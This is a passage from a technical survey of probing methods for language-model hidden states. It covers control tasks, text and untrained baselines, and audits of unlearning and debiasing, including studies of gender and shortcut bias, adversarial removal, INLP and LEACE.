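The code length depends on the probabilities the probe assigns, so confident errors increase it sharply. In *Cosine Misleads*, a probe on one version of the model answered 66% of questions correctly, but its average loss was 1.307 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Predicting the overall letter frequencies for every question would have given a lower loss, 1.267 nats. An auditor who chose the penalty on the weights for accuracy alone could get a similar result and mistake it for missing information. Validation loss is a better basis for choosing the penalty when measuring compression.

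### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a good probe should be a simple one. They took the purpose of probing to be an estimate of mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

T is the property, R is the hidden state, H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. No probe can have an expected loss below H(T | R), so H(T) minus a probe's expected loss never overestimates the information the hidden state carries about the property. The probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. On this view, learning a task from hidden states is the same as finding the structure in them.

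They then proved that the estimate measures nothing specific to the model. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so the states can't hold more information about a property than the sentence does. If every sentence also produces different states, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its states, so the two hold the same amount of information about the property.

The proof also applies to the model after training. As long as both models give different prompts different hidden states, a perfect estimate would show no change in any audit, even if unlearning had erased every trace of a person's birthplace from the weights. Training can still change how much work it takes to extract the birthplace, but to measure that, an auditor has to limit the probe or penalize the work it does.

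Pimentel and colleagues accepted that ease of extraction was reasonable to study and called for a rigorous definition of it. Description length is one candidate. Their experiments show why a definition is necessary. They compared BERT, a language model that reads each word in context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's states must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors, yet the estimate of that information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, which is impossible in theory. The discrepancy came from fitting probes on finite data.

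Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks directly. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label each word had in training, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorising, since people learn much of a language by memorising words. Their objection is fair when the probe is used to study language, but an audit of facts tests whether the model has memorised, for example, a birthplace, and a probe that memorises the birthplace from the auditor's labels makes it harder to tell whether the model has.

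Their alternative keeps the real labels and replaces the hidden state with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word, to see how much information the context adds. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to control a probe. The two camps therefore disagree more about the purpose of a probe than about method.

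### Control scores depend on the model too

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that contradicts this. They put the sentence and the word in question into a prompt and had a frozen GPT-2 produce the part-of-speech tag itself, instead of training a classifier on its hidden states. They trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens before the prompt. They expected this method to learn little on its own, and one test supported this. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, prompting scored 13.1%, hardly better than the 12.6% for always giving the most common tag.

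The control task pointed the other way:

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Control tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods. But its control accuracy dropped from 74.5% to 7.7% when GPT-2's weights were random, so most of its success at memorising must have depended on what GPT-2 had learned. Random tags are easier to attach to words when a trained model represents each word distinctly. Li and colleagues note that the prefix has trained parameters of its own, and that a network with random weights may be too noisy for a prefix to steer, so the 13.1% doesn't prove that prompting has little capacity.

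ELMo shows the same dependence with an ordinary linear probe. Hewitt and Liang found that real-tag accuracy was 97.2% on its first layer and 96.6% on its second, which makes the first layer look slightly better. But control accuracy was also higher on the first layer, at 71.2% compared with 65.2% on the second. They explained that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe used this as a shortcut to the part of speech.

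Training can therefore change selectivity without changing the property an auditor cares about, but it doesn't always. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed two Pythia language models through training and found that control scores barely moved, so selectivity rose and fell with the real score. For the length of grammatical dependencies, selectivity was negative throughout because a word's identity was easier to read than its distance from the word it depends on. The steady rise in selectivity was still informative.

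An audit should therefore report the real score and the control score for each model as well as the difference. Suppose the original model has real accuracy of 0.90 and control accuracy of 0.60. Here are three results that selectivity alone would misrepresent or leave ambiguous:

| After training | Real | Control | Selectivity | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | The property has become harder to decode, and the labels are as easy to memorise as before. |
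| Case B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | The hidden states have become harder to read in general, perhaps through damage to the model. |
| Case C | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | The property is as decodable as before. Only memorising has become harder. |

Case B is a particular risk in unlearning, where an aggressive method can damage much more than the model's knowledge of the forget set. An auditor who looked only at selectivity would see that it was still 0.30 and report no change.

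### Baselines from text and from untrained networks

A probe can also succeed by picking up the wording of a prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) tests whether hidden states reveal how demanding a question is, on a six-level scale that teachers use. Guessing would give 16.7% accuracy, but a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 73%. A probe that reached 73% would therefore have been no evidence about the model.

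It is worth trying several text baselines and keeping the best. In that study, sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate language model) reached only 62%, though they would seem the stronger choice. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried several combinations of word statistics and classifier and kept the best, which its activation probe still clearly beat on new datasets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a text baseline built from sequences of three to five characters, and a random projection of each hidden state to 64 numbers. The projection keeps part of the original state, so its score measures how well the property survives compression and should not be used as the chance level.

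A sharper test uses prompts whose wording points to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes 220 such queries in a study of whether hidden states show which capabilities a request calls for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the capability 79% of the time, while three text baselines scored about 62%. This is good evidence that the probes used more than surface wording, although a probe can still respond to some other feature that the model computes and that correlates with the label.

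In a before-and-after audit, both models receive the same prompts, so the text baseline gets the same score for both. It can't explain a difference between the models, but it helps to interpret the probe's score after training. If people's names hint at where they were born, a text classifier might predict which of 12 cities a person was born in with accuracy 0.25, where chance is 0.083. If the probe on an unlearned model also scores 0.25, the model may not have retained any birthplaces, because the names alone are enough to reach that accuracy.

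Probing an untrained network tests how much of the score comes from the architecture and the input together. The auditor must state which weights were random. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Their probe still reached 95.7% on parts of speech, against 97.8% for the first layer of the trained model. Compression separated the two more clearly, at 38.5 for the randomised model and 58.8 for the trained one. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, and the score of a logistic regression probe fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. The experiments differ in other ways, but ELMo's trained word vectors probably explain much of why its score fell so much less.

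For unlearning, neither kind of untrained network can replace a never-taught reference. An untrained network lacks the forget set and everything else the model learned about names, cities and English. A probe that does better on the unlearned model than on an untrained one may just be using that general knowledge.

### Control labels matched by position

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) show how to build a control when the likely shortcut is known. They had two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason step by step through 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. They saved the hidden state at each token of the reasoning and copied it into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. They then trained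 a linear probe to predict the label from the state.

Earlier work had found that states from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. Neighbouring states in a chain of reasoning are also strongly correlated, which filled the data with near-duplicates. They therefore put all the states from a question in the same fifth of the data and scored each fifth with a probe trained on the other four. No question appeared in both the training and test data, but the same positions still did, so they assigned the control labels by position.

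They made two sets of control labels. For the origin control, every state at a given position in the reasoning received the same random label. A probe can learn these labels only by detecting position, so its score measures how easily position can be read from the states. For the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Early positions kept their higher success rate, but which states were labeled successful became random. This second score is the score a probe would get using only each position's success rate.

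At the layer reported for Llama, the average AUROC was 0.836 for the real labels, 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control. Position was therefore quite easy to read, but knowing it would have raised the AUROC only about 0.05 above chance. The exception was a causal judgement task in Qwen, where the probe scored 0.524, below the origin control.

The gap may be inflated for two reasons. First, the control probes used the penalty that worked best for the real labels, and a penalty chosen for the control labels might have raised their scores. Second, shuffling within a position mixes states from different questions. If some questions are easier than others, a probe could score higher on the real labels, but not on the shuffled ones, by recognising easy questions. Computing AUROC within each question and then averaging would remove that advantage.

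*Refit the Probe* (2026) preserves position in another way. It trained small networks to track a property along a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For the control, it assigned the full series of labels from one sequence to another. On the odd-or-even task, control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes came close to 1. An auditor of safety tuning could apply the same idea to prompt length. If harmful prompts tend to be longer, shuffling labels only among prompts of equal length shows how much a probe could gain from length alone.

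### Running the audit on both models

The auditor should use the same kind of probe, list of penalties and rule for choosing among them for both models, but apply the rule to each model separately, in case training has shrunk the hidden states. The chosen penalties may therefore differ. The choice must not involve the test examples. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose each penalty by splitting the training questions again, fitting on one part and validating on the rest. They also split the questions the same way for both models, so the two sets of scores covered the same cases.

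*Knowing Before Answering* reports probe accuracy with real and shuffled labels for one small language model, OLMo-2-1B, at four stages of training. With real labels, accuracy was 0.75 for the base model, 0.77 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.77 after DPO and 0.78 for the final instruction-tuned version. With shuffled labels, it stayed between 0.332 and 0.337. Post-training therefore left the probed information about as decodable as before. The shuffled scores varied by about 0.01 between runs, so the order of the last three stages means little.

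The main result of an unlearning audit on birthplaces would be a probe's accuracy on people it was not fitted on, for the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model never taught the birthplaces. The auditor should report this alongside the text baseline and a control that attaches random labels to templates, since templates may recur even when people don't. If the probe's accuracy hardly changes after unlearning, compression can show whether the probe now has to be fitted on more people to reach it. The auditor should draw the random labels several times, because one lucky draw can shift selectivity by a few points. *Refit the Probe* used ten shuffles and three trained copies of each network.

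Uncertainty should also be calculated from the number of people rather than the number of prompts. If a person's prompts tend to succeed or fail together, 480 prompts about 48 people contain little more information than 48 prompts. At an accuracy near one half, the standard error is then about 0.07, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 could easily be chance. Resampling people with all their prompts, and using the same people for both models each time, gives a confidence interval for the change that accounts for this grouping.

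## Debiasing audits in which outputs and probes disagreed

Auditing a model's internals after changing its behaviour began in research on debiasing. Three studies from 2019, 2021 and 2022 established methods that audits from 2025 and 2026 still largely use, although the early studies worked with word vectors and language models that are tiny by current standards.

### Word vectors without a gender direction

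The 2019 study concerns fixed word vectors, also called word embeddings. Three years earlier, Bolukbasi and colleagues had measured a word's gender bias as its projection on the direction from "she" to "he",

bias(w) = w · (he − she),

where each word stands for its vector. Their debiasing method sets the projection to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, as "mother" is. In 2018 Zhao and colleagues instead trained new vectors with a loss that pushes gender into the last coordinate, which users can then drop. Both methods greatly reduce the projection.

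Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the debiased vectors still revealed each word's former bias. They took the 5,000 most biased words, leaving out words like "mother", and labelled each one male or female by its projection before debiasing. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of these words and tested it on the other 4,000. They also split the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters, without using the labels, and checked how well the clusters matched the former bias (all figures are percentages, and guessing gives 50):

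| Debiasing method | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | Clusters, before | Clusters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender direction removed (2016) | 98.3 | 88.9 | 99.9 | 92.5 |
| Gender kept in one coordinate (2018) | 98.7 | 96.5 | 100 | 85.6 |

The classifier was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, so its accuracy is not evidence that the former bias is linearly decodable. The clustering results are better evidence because k-means assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, which puts a flat boundary between the clusters. A linear classifier can therefore separate the 1,000 most biased words with 92.5% accuracy for one debiasing method and 85.6% for the other. K-means does not use labels, so these accuracies cannot come from memorising them, although these extreme words are also the easiest to separate.

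Removing one direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. Suppose the first coordinate is the gender direction, with words about sport near (0.5, 1) and words about fashion near (−0.5, −1). Setting that coordinate to zero moves the groups to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are still easy to tell apart. In the real vectors, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg counted the male-biased words among each word's nearest neighbours. The 2016 method lowered the correlation between this count and the word's original bias from 0.74 to 0.69.

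The words labelled male and female also differed in topic, which limits what these results show. The male end included "rookie" and "training camp", and the female end included "petite" and "breastfeeding". Vectors trained on text without any stereotypes might still group sports words together, and a classifier could then score well above 50% by recognising topics. Gonen and Goldberg had no such vectors for comparison. They were concerned that a résumé classifier could learn from some of these words to favour men and extend the preference to other words. The experiments show that the vectors would allow this, but they don't measure how often it happens.

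Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a network on debiased vectors to predict from an online biography which of 28 occupations a person had. For each occupation, they measured the gap between the shares of women and men the network classified correctly, and averaged these gaps. They then fitted a logistic probe for gender to the network's last hidden layer.

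| Input to the network | Gender probe accuracy | Average gap | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.86 | 0.091 | 0.818 |
| 2016 debiasing | 0.88 | 0.119 | 0.807 |
| Gender direction removed from all words, including "he" and "she" | 0.66 | 0.069 | 0.817 |
| Original vectors, gendered words deleted from the text | 0.68 | 0.070 | 0.804 |

The 2016 method made the network more biased. Prost and colleagues explain that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and that the small gender components of these words act as noise that partly hides the signal from words like "he". Debiasing only the neutral words removes the noise and keeps the signal. The probe and the gap ranked the four versions in the same order, so the probe was a good indicator of behaviour here, though four versions is a small sample. Even in the best case, gender was still partly decodable,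 since the probe scored above the 0.54 expected from always guessing the more common gender.

### A shortcut that became easier to decode

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied a different kind of bias, in which models learn shortcuts that work on a training set but not in general. Their models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In MultiNLI, a standard training set for this task, a sentence is more likely to follow if all its words also occur in the other sentence. A model can exploit this without attending to word order. The HANS challenge set contains pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer, like "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer".

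They fine-tuned BERT normally and with several debiasing methods, all of which use a weak second model to capture the shortcut. In debiased focal loss, the loss on each example is

−(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m,

where p_b is the probability that the weak model gives the correct answer, p_m is the main model's probability for it, and γ sets the strength. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, while one with probability 0.2 has a weight of 0.64. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails. Another method, product of experts, adds the two models' log-probabilities during training, so the main model only has to supply what the weak one lacks. Confidence regularisation trains the main model to copy a teacher whose confidence is scaled down on examples that the shortcut solves.

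Mendelson and Belinkov then froze each model and fitted a linear probe to the state that BERT passes to its final classifier. The probe predicted whether all the words of the second sentence occurred in the first, and half of its examples were positive. They reported accuracy and compression, which is higher when the probe needs fewer bits to encode the labels. The HANS column covers only pairs in which the words overlap but the sentence doesn't follow. All figures are averages over five runs:

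| Model | Probe accuracy (%) | Compression | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 59.7 | 1.4 | – |
| BERT before fine-tuning | 77.4 | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.8 | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts | 90.9 | 3.6 | 63.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 92.3 | 4.6 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | 93.0 | 4.9 | 74.0 |

Every debiased model did better on HANS than the ordinary model, and the overlap was easier to decode from its hidden states. Increasing γ from 1 to 4 also increased compression, which is useful evidence because nothing else about the method changed. Average compression on nine other linguistic properties, such as tense, was only slightly higher in the debiased models than in the ordinary one, so the hidden states had not simply become easier to decode in general.

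The relation between compression and performance is looser than the overall trend suggests. Confidence regularisation had higher compression than product of experts but did worse on HANS. Across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the correlation between improvement on a challenge set and compression ranged from −0.26 to 0.76. Each correlation covered only six to eight models, too few for any to be significant at the 5% level on its own. On SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, two debiased models improved on HANS although their compression for overlap was lower than the ordinary model's. The right answer in the HANS column is always "doesn't follow", so a model that always gave this answer would score 100%, and part of the improvement could be a general shift towards it.

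This result means an auditor can't treat a high probe score as a sign of biased behaviour. On MultiNLI, an auditor who did so would have judged the ordinary model the least biased, although it did worst on HANS. Mendelson and Belinkov didn't test whether further training could make the debiased models use the shortcut again, so their study doesn't show whether high compression predicts its return.

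### Why avoiding a shortcut might require representing it

One possible interpretation is that a model needs to detect the shortcut to correct for it. Suppose a model's evidence that one sentence follows from another is e = m + o, where m comes from the meaning and o is a bonus for overlapping words. For the lawyer and the judge, let m = −1 and o = 2. Then e = 1, and the model wrongly answers "follows". If the hidden state also contains o separately, the final layer can calculate e − o = −1 and get the right answer. A linear probe could then read o from the state, so debiasing would have both improved the answer and made the shortcut easier to decode.

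This mechanism is possible, but the probing results don't establish it. A model that computed m without mixing in o would have nothing to correct. The overlap might also become easier to decode because comparing two sentences word by word is a sensible step towards understanding their relationship. Mendelson and Belinkov note that easier extraction isn't necessarily bad.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of a similar effect for race. It compared base Llama 3 models with their post-trained, or "aligned", versions. When asked directly, the 70-billion-parameter aligned model endorsed stereotypes about Black people in 8% of cases, compared with 50% for the base model. But when asked to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", it gave the stereotyped pairing in 91% of cases, compared with 64% for the base model. An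 unbiased model would score 50% on this test. Tests on the 8-billion-parameter versions suggested that the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colours, while the base model represented both the colour and the racial meanings.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the aligned 8B model's hidden states for the two words with states from a text explicitly about race. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97% to 71%. Making race more prominent inside the model reduced the bias, which fits the idea that a model can use an attribute to avoid discriminating by it. But the new states may just have triggered caution the model had learned for any text about race, without any correction like the subtraction above. The study also copied hidden states rather than using probes, so it doesn't show how a linear probe's score would have changed.

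### Retraining only the final classifier

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested directly whether bias could return. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict occupations from biographies. The model has an encoder, which produces the hidden states, and a single linear layer that turns them into occupation scores. They debiased it by changing only the training data. Subsampling discards biographies until each occupation has equal numbers of women and men, and oversampling repeats biographies to reach the same balance. Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband".

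For each occupation, they calculated the share of women identified correctly minus the share of men. Their main measure was the correlation between these gaps and the percentage of women in each occupation. A high value means that the model favours whichever gender is more common in an occupation. Halving every gap would leave the correlation unchanged, so they also added up the absolute gaps to measure their size.

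They then froze each encoder, discarded its final layer and trained a new one on the original, unbalanced biographies. The new layer would have no gender information to use if debiasing had removed it from the hidden states, but the gaps should return if the old layer had only stopped using it.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Correlation, before retraining | Correlation, after | Summed gaps, before | Summed gaps, after |
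|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Subsampling seemed by far the best method until retraining the final layer brought the correlation from 0.32 back up to 0.70. The probe results had already given reason for doubt, because compression fell only from 4.12 to 3.57, well within the variation between runs (the standard deviation was more than 1.2 for both models). A further experiment used an encoder that had never been fine-tuned. Training only the final layer on subsampled data gave a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.84 for the original data. The hidden states were identical in both cases, so the final layer accounted for the whole difference.

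Scrubbing had the opposite pattern. Compression fell by more than half, but the correlation only fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Two other measures improved more. The summed gaps fell by about 16%, and the difference between women and men in how reliable a predicted occupation was fell from 9.45 to 4.93, where 0 would mean no difference. Retraining changed these results very little. So low compression correctly predicted that little bias would return, but it was a poor guide to how much bias remained. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue more generally that biased associations in a model and unequal performance across groups can be independent.

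Retraining on unbalanced data can also create bias, so the test needs baselines. The ordinary encoder, retrained in the same way, shows how large the correlation becomes without debiasing. The opposite baseline would be an encoder with no gender information, and the scrubbed encoder comes closest to that. After retraining, the correlation was 0.71 for the scrubbed encoder and 0.70 for the subsampled one, so the subsampled encoder was no worse by this measure. It was worse on the summed gaps, and it scored 8.37 on the reliability measure, against 5.24 for the scrubbed encoder.

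Across all runs, compression explained 5% of the variation in the correlation before retraining and 30% afterwards. For the reliability measure, these figures were 20% and 57%. With DeBERTa, a different encoder, compression explained only 2% of the variation in the correlation before retraining and 12% afterwards. Compression is therefore better at predicting the bias a new final layer would have than the bias the model currently shows, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the retraining test.

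Probes and behaviour agreed much better on a second task, in which the model had to decide which person a pronoun referred to. Orgad and colleagues measured how much better it did on sentences that matched occupational stereotypes than on those that contradicted them. Adding training examples with male and female characters swapped reduced this advantage from 6.6 points to 2.3, and compression from 1.98 to 1.50. After retraining, the advantage was 3.7 points, still well below the 6.1 for the retrained ordinary model. Compression explained 82% of the variation in the advantage before retraining and 71% after.

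Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrained the final layers of bird classifiers on balanced data. The models classified photographs of birds as land or water species, and most of the original training photographs showed the expected background. On the hardest combination of bird and background, an ordinary model scored 68.8% and one trained to be robust scored 90.6%. With retrained final layers, they scored 91.1% and 90%. The robust training had therefore mostly changed how the last layer weighted the features, much as subsampling did for occupations. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that spurious correlations could still mislead models retrained this way.

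### Audits from 2025 and 2026

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025), the closest recent repeat, measured the compression of gender in debiased versions of BERT and RoBERTa. In BERT-large's final layer, compression was 23.1 before debiasing. Further training on text with altered gender terms reduced it only to 20.3, while training on such text from the start reduced it to 12.0. Yet the two debiased models scored nearly the same on two of three bias benchmarks. On DiFair, one of the two, they scored 84.6 and 84.3 out of 100, compared with 58.7 for the original model. In the smaller BERT-base, stronger dropout slightly improved all three benchmark scores but raised compression from 23.5 to 24.6.

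These results support the finding that outputs can improve while hidden states barely change. They don't support a general rule that debiasing makes bias easier to decode, since compression fell in some models and rose in others. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found that fine-tuning on occupations, without debiasing, greatly reduced the compression of gender. But they fine-tuned only the original models, so we don't know whether the debiased BERT-large with a compression of 20.3 would have regained more bias than the one with 12.0.

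The evidence for larger models is less direct. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of applications with typically Black names and 27.27% of those with typically White names. The distance between the average hidden states for the two groups grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-last. But hidden states also get larger in later layers, and the distance was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46. Before instruction tuning, the model approved every application, so that version offered no useful comparison. The study shows that nearly equal approval rates can coexist with a difference in hidden states, but not that tuning suppressed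 a bias the model used to express.

Tripathy and Buckmann also made the model discriminate by training only 5,888 added parameters on 500 pairs of applications. This is weaker evidence of returning bias than Orgad and colleagues' retraining test, because the loss rewarded denying applicants with Black-associated names. In Orgad and colleagues' test, the gender gap came back after training on ordinary occupation labels alone. To find out whether the model's existing representation of race made the discrimination easier to learn, an auditor could train the model in the same way to reject an arbitrary half of the names from one group, then compare how quickly it learned the two tasks.

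A model's outputs can also disagree with each other. *Redirected, Not Removed*, a 2026 audit of stereotyping, reports that one model's stereotype score was 0.16 when it judged the plausibility of answers and 0.87 when it completed sentences. Representations can also depend on the task. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) reports that intervening on the part of Gemma's hidden states that encoded race reduced bias by 37 to 57%, but that a seemingly harmless change to the prompt template could change which part encoded race. An audit that uses one template for both the outputs and the probe may therefore miss bias that another template would reveal.

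A low probe score after debiasing may also reflect only the choice of test sentences. Suppose a probe can decode gender perfectly from sentences that mention it, but only 30% do, and the rest get scores between those of the male and female sentences. If we pair a random sentence about a man with one about a woman, the probability that at least one mentions gender is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and the probe ranks these pairs correctly. It guesses right on half of the other 49%, so its AUROC is 0.51 + 0.245 = 0.755. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) derives a general formula for this effect and shows that the smallest detectable share of sentences mentioning gender shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The paper describes an auditor who tests one model and gets an AUROC of 1.0 on sentences that all mention gender, 0.70 on realistic text, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences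 with fewer mentions. For the last sample, the auditor should report that the test was too weak, not that the model was unbiased.

The kind of probe still matters, as it did for word vectors in 2019. *FairSplit* (2026) describes a method that divides a model's representation into a part meant to carry a sensitive attribute and a part meant to be free of it. On features from CLIP, a model that links images and text, linear probes predicted the attribute from the supposedly free part with 50 to 64% accuracy, weighting each group equally. A probe with two hidden layers recovered the attribute from that part in every setting tested.

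## Erasing whatever a probe can read

Some methods train against a probe, changing the hidden states until the probe can no longer predict the attribute from them. As with the unlearning method RMU, a low score from that probe is then weak evidence that the attribute has been removed, and the auditor still has to find out what other classifiers can recover.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal trains a model and a probe against each other. Let h(x) be the hidden state for a text x, c a classifier that predicts the main task's label y, and a the probe for the attribute z, usually called the adversary. The adversary minimises its own loss L(a(h(x)), z), while the rest of the model minimises

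L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(a(h(x)), z),

where λ sets the strength of the second term. The model's loss therefore falls when the main classifier does well and when the adversary does badly.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. A small recurrent network predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The attributes to remove were the author's race (inferred from location and wording), gender and age. Every label was balanced, so guessing gives 50%. After 50 passes through the sentiment data, the adversary for race scored 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it scored 56.0%. They repeated this for other tasks and attributes, and in every case the adversary was close to 50% (figures are the new classifier's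 accuracy, in percent):

| Main task | Attribute | Network trained without adversary | Network trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training made the attributes harder to recover, but much less so than the adversary's score suggested. A likely reason is that the network is only trained against the adversary's current weights. It can lower the adversary's accuracy by changing how it encodes the information, much like the rotation that makes a transferred probe fail, and the adversary then has to keep relearning the encoding. A new classifier can recover the attributes more easily because it is trained on frozen states, whose encoding no longer changes.

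Elazar and Goldberg also ruled out the possibility that the network had removed the attributes only from its training tweets. Classifiers fitted on 90% of those tweets still recovered the attributes from the other 10%, with accuracy between 58.1% and 64.3%. Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. In the sentiment task, five adversaries at once lowered the accuracy of recovering race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network failed to learn the main task. An adversary with 2,000 hidden units instead of 300 slightly raised the accuracy of recovery, to 58.1%.

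### Projecting out the probe's direction

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the debiasing method that deletes one probe direction after another, comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. For a yes-or-no attribute, a round with probe weights w replaces every hidden state h with

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

The projection h′ = Ph, with P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖², removes the component of h along the probe's weight vector w. Every h′ then lies in the nullspace of w, the set of vectors whose dot product with w is zero, so the probe gives every input the same score. Each further round trains a new probe and removes its direction in the same way, until no new probe beats guessing the most common label.

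A small example shows why one round may not be enough. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, let e and f be independent noise with a standard normal distribution, and let

h₁ = y + e + f and h₂ = f.

The second coordinate, h₂ = f, doesn't predict the class by itself, but subtracting it from the first cancels some of the noise, since h₁ − h₂ = y + e. The best linear probe therefore has w = (1, −1) and is right 84% of the time. Projecting out that direction sets both coordinates to (h₁ + h₂)/2, which equals (y + e + 2f)/2, and a new probe is still right 67% of the time. Projecting out the new probe's direction sets every state to (0, 0), which erases f as well as the class, although f is unrelated to the class.

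Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased words from female-biased ones fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. They had expected this, because INLP removes only the information that linear classifiers can use.

### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs only one step. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves the theorem it relies on, which states that every class has the same mean hidden state if and only if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any loss that is convex in the prediction.

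One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. If every class has mean μ, then within each class the average loss of any linear predictor Wh + b is at least the loss of predicting Wμ + b. That prediction is the same for every class, so a constant predictor does at least as well as the linear one.

For the other half, suppose that two classes have different means μ₁ and μ₀, and that a share π of the examples belongs to class 1. Start a logistic probe at the best constant predictor, with w = 0. The slope of its expected loss with respect to w is

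−π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

This isn't zero, so a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. In the example above, INLP's first projection moved the class means from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (½, ½) and (−½, −½). These still differ, so a second probe could succeed.

LEACE makes the means equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. For two classes its formula reduces to

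h′ = h − (v·(h − μ) / v·δ) δ, with v = Σ⁻¹δ.

Here δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, assumed to be invertible. LEACE measures each state along v, which allows for correlated noise, but corrects it along δ. INLP uses w for both. In the example, v points along (1, −1) and δ along (1, 0), so LEACE turns every state into (f, f), which removes the class completely and keeps f.

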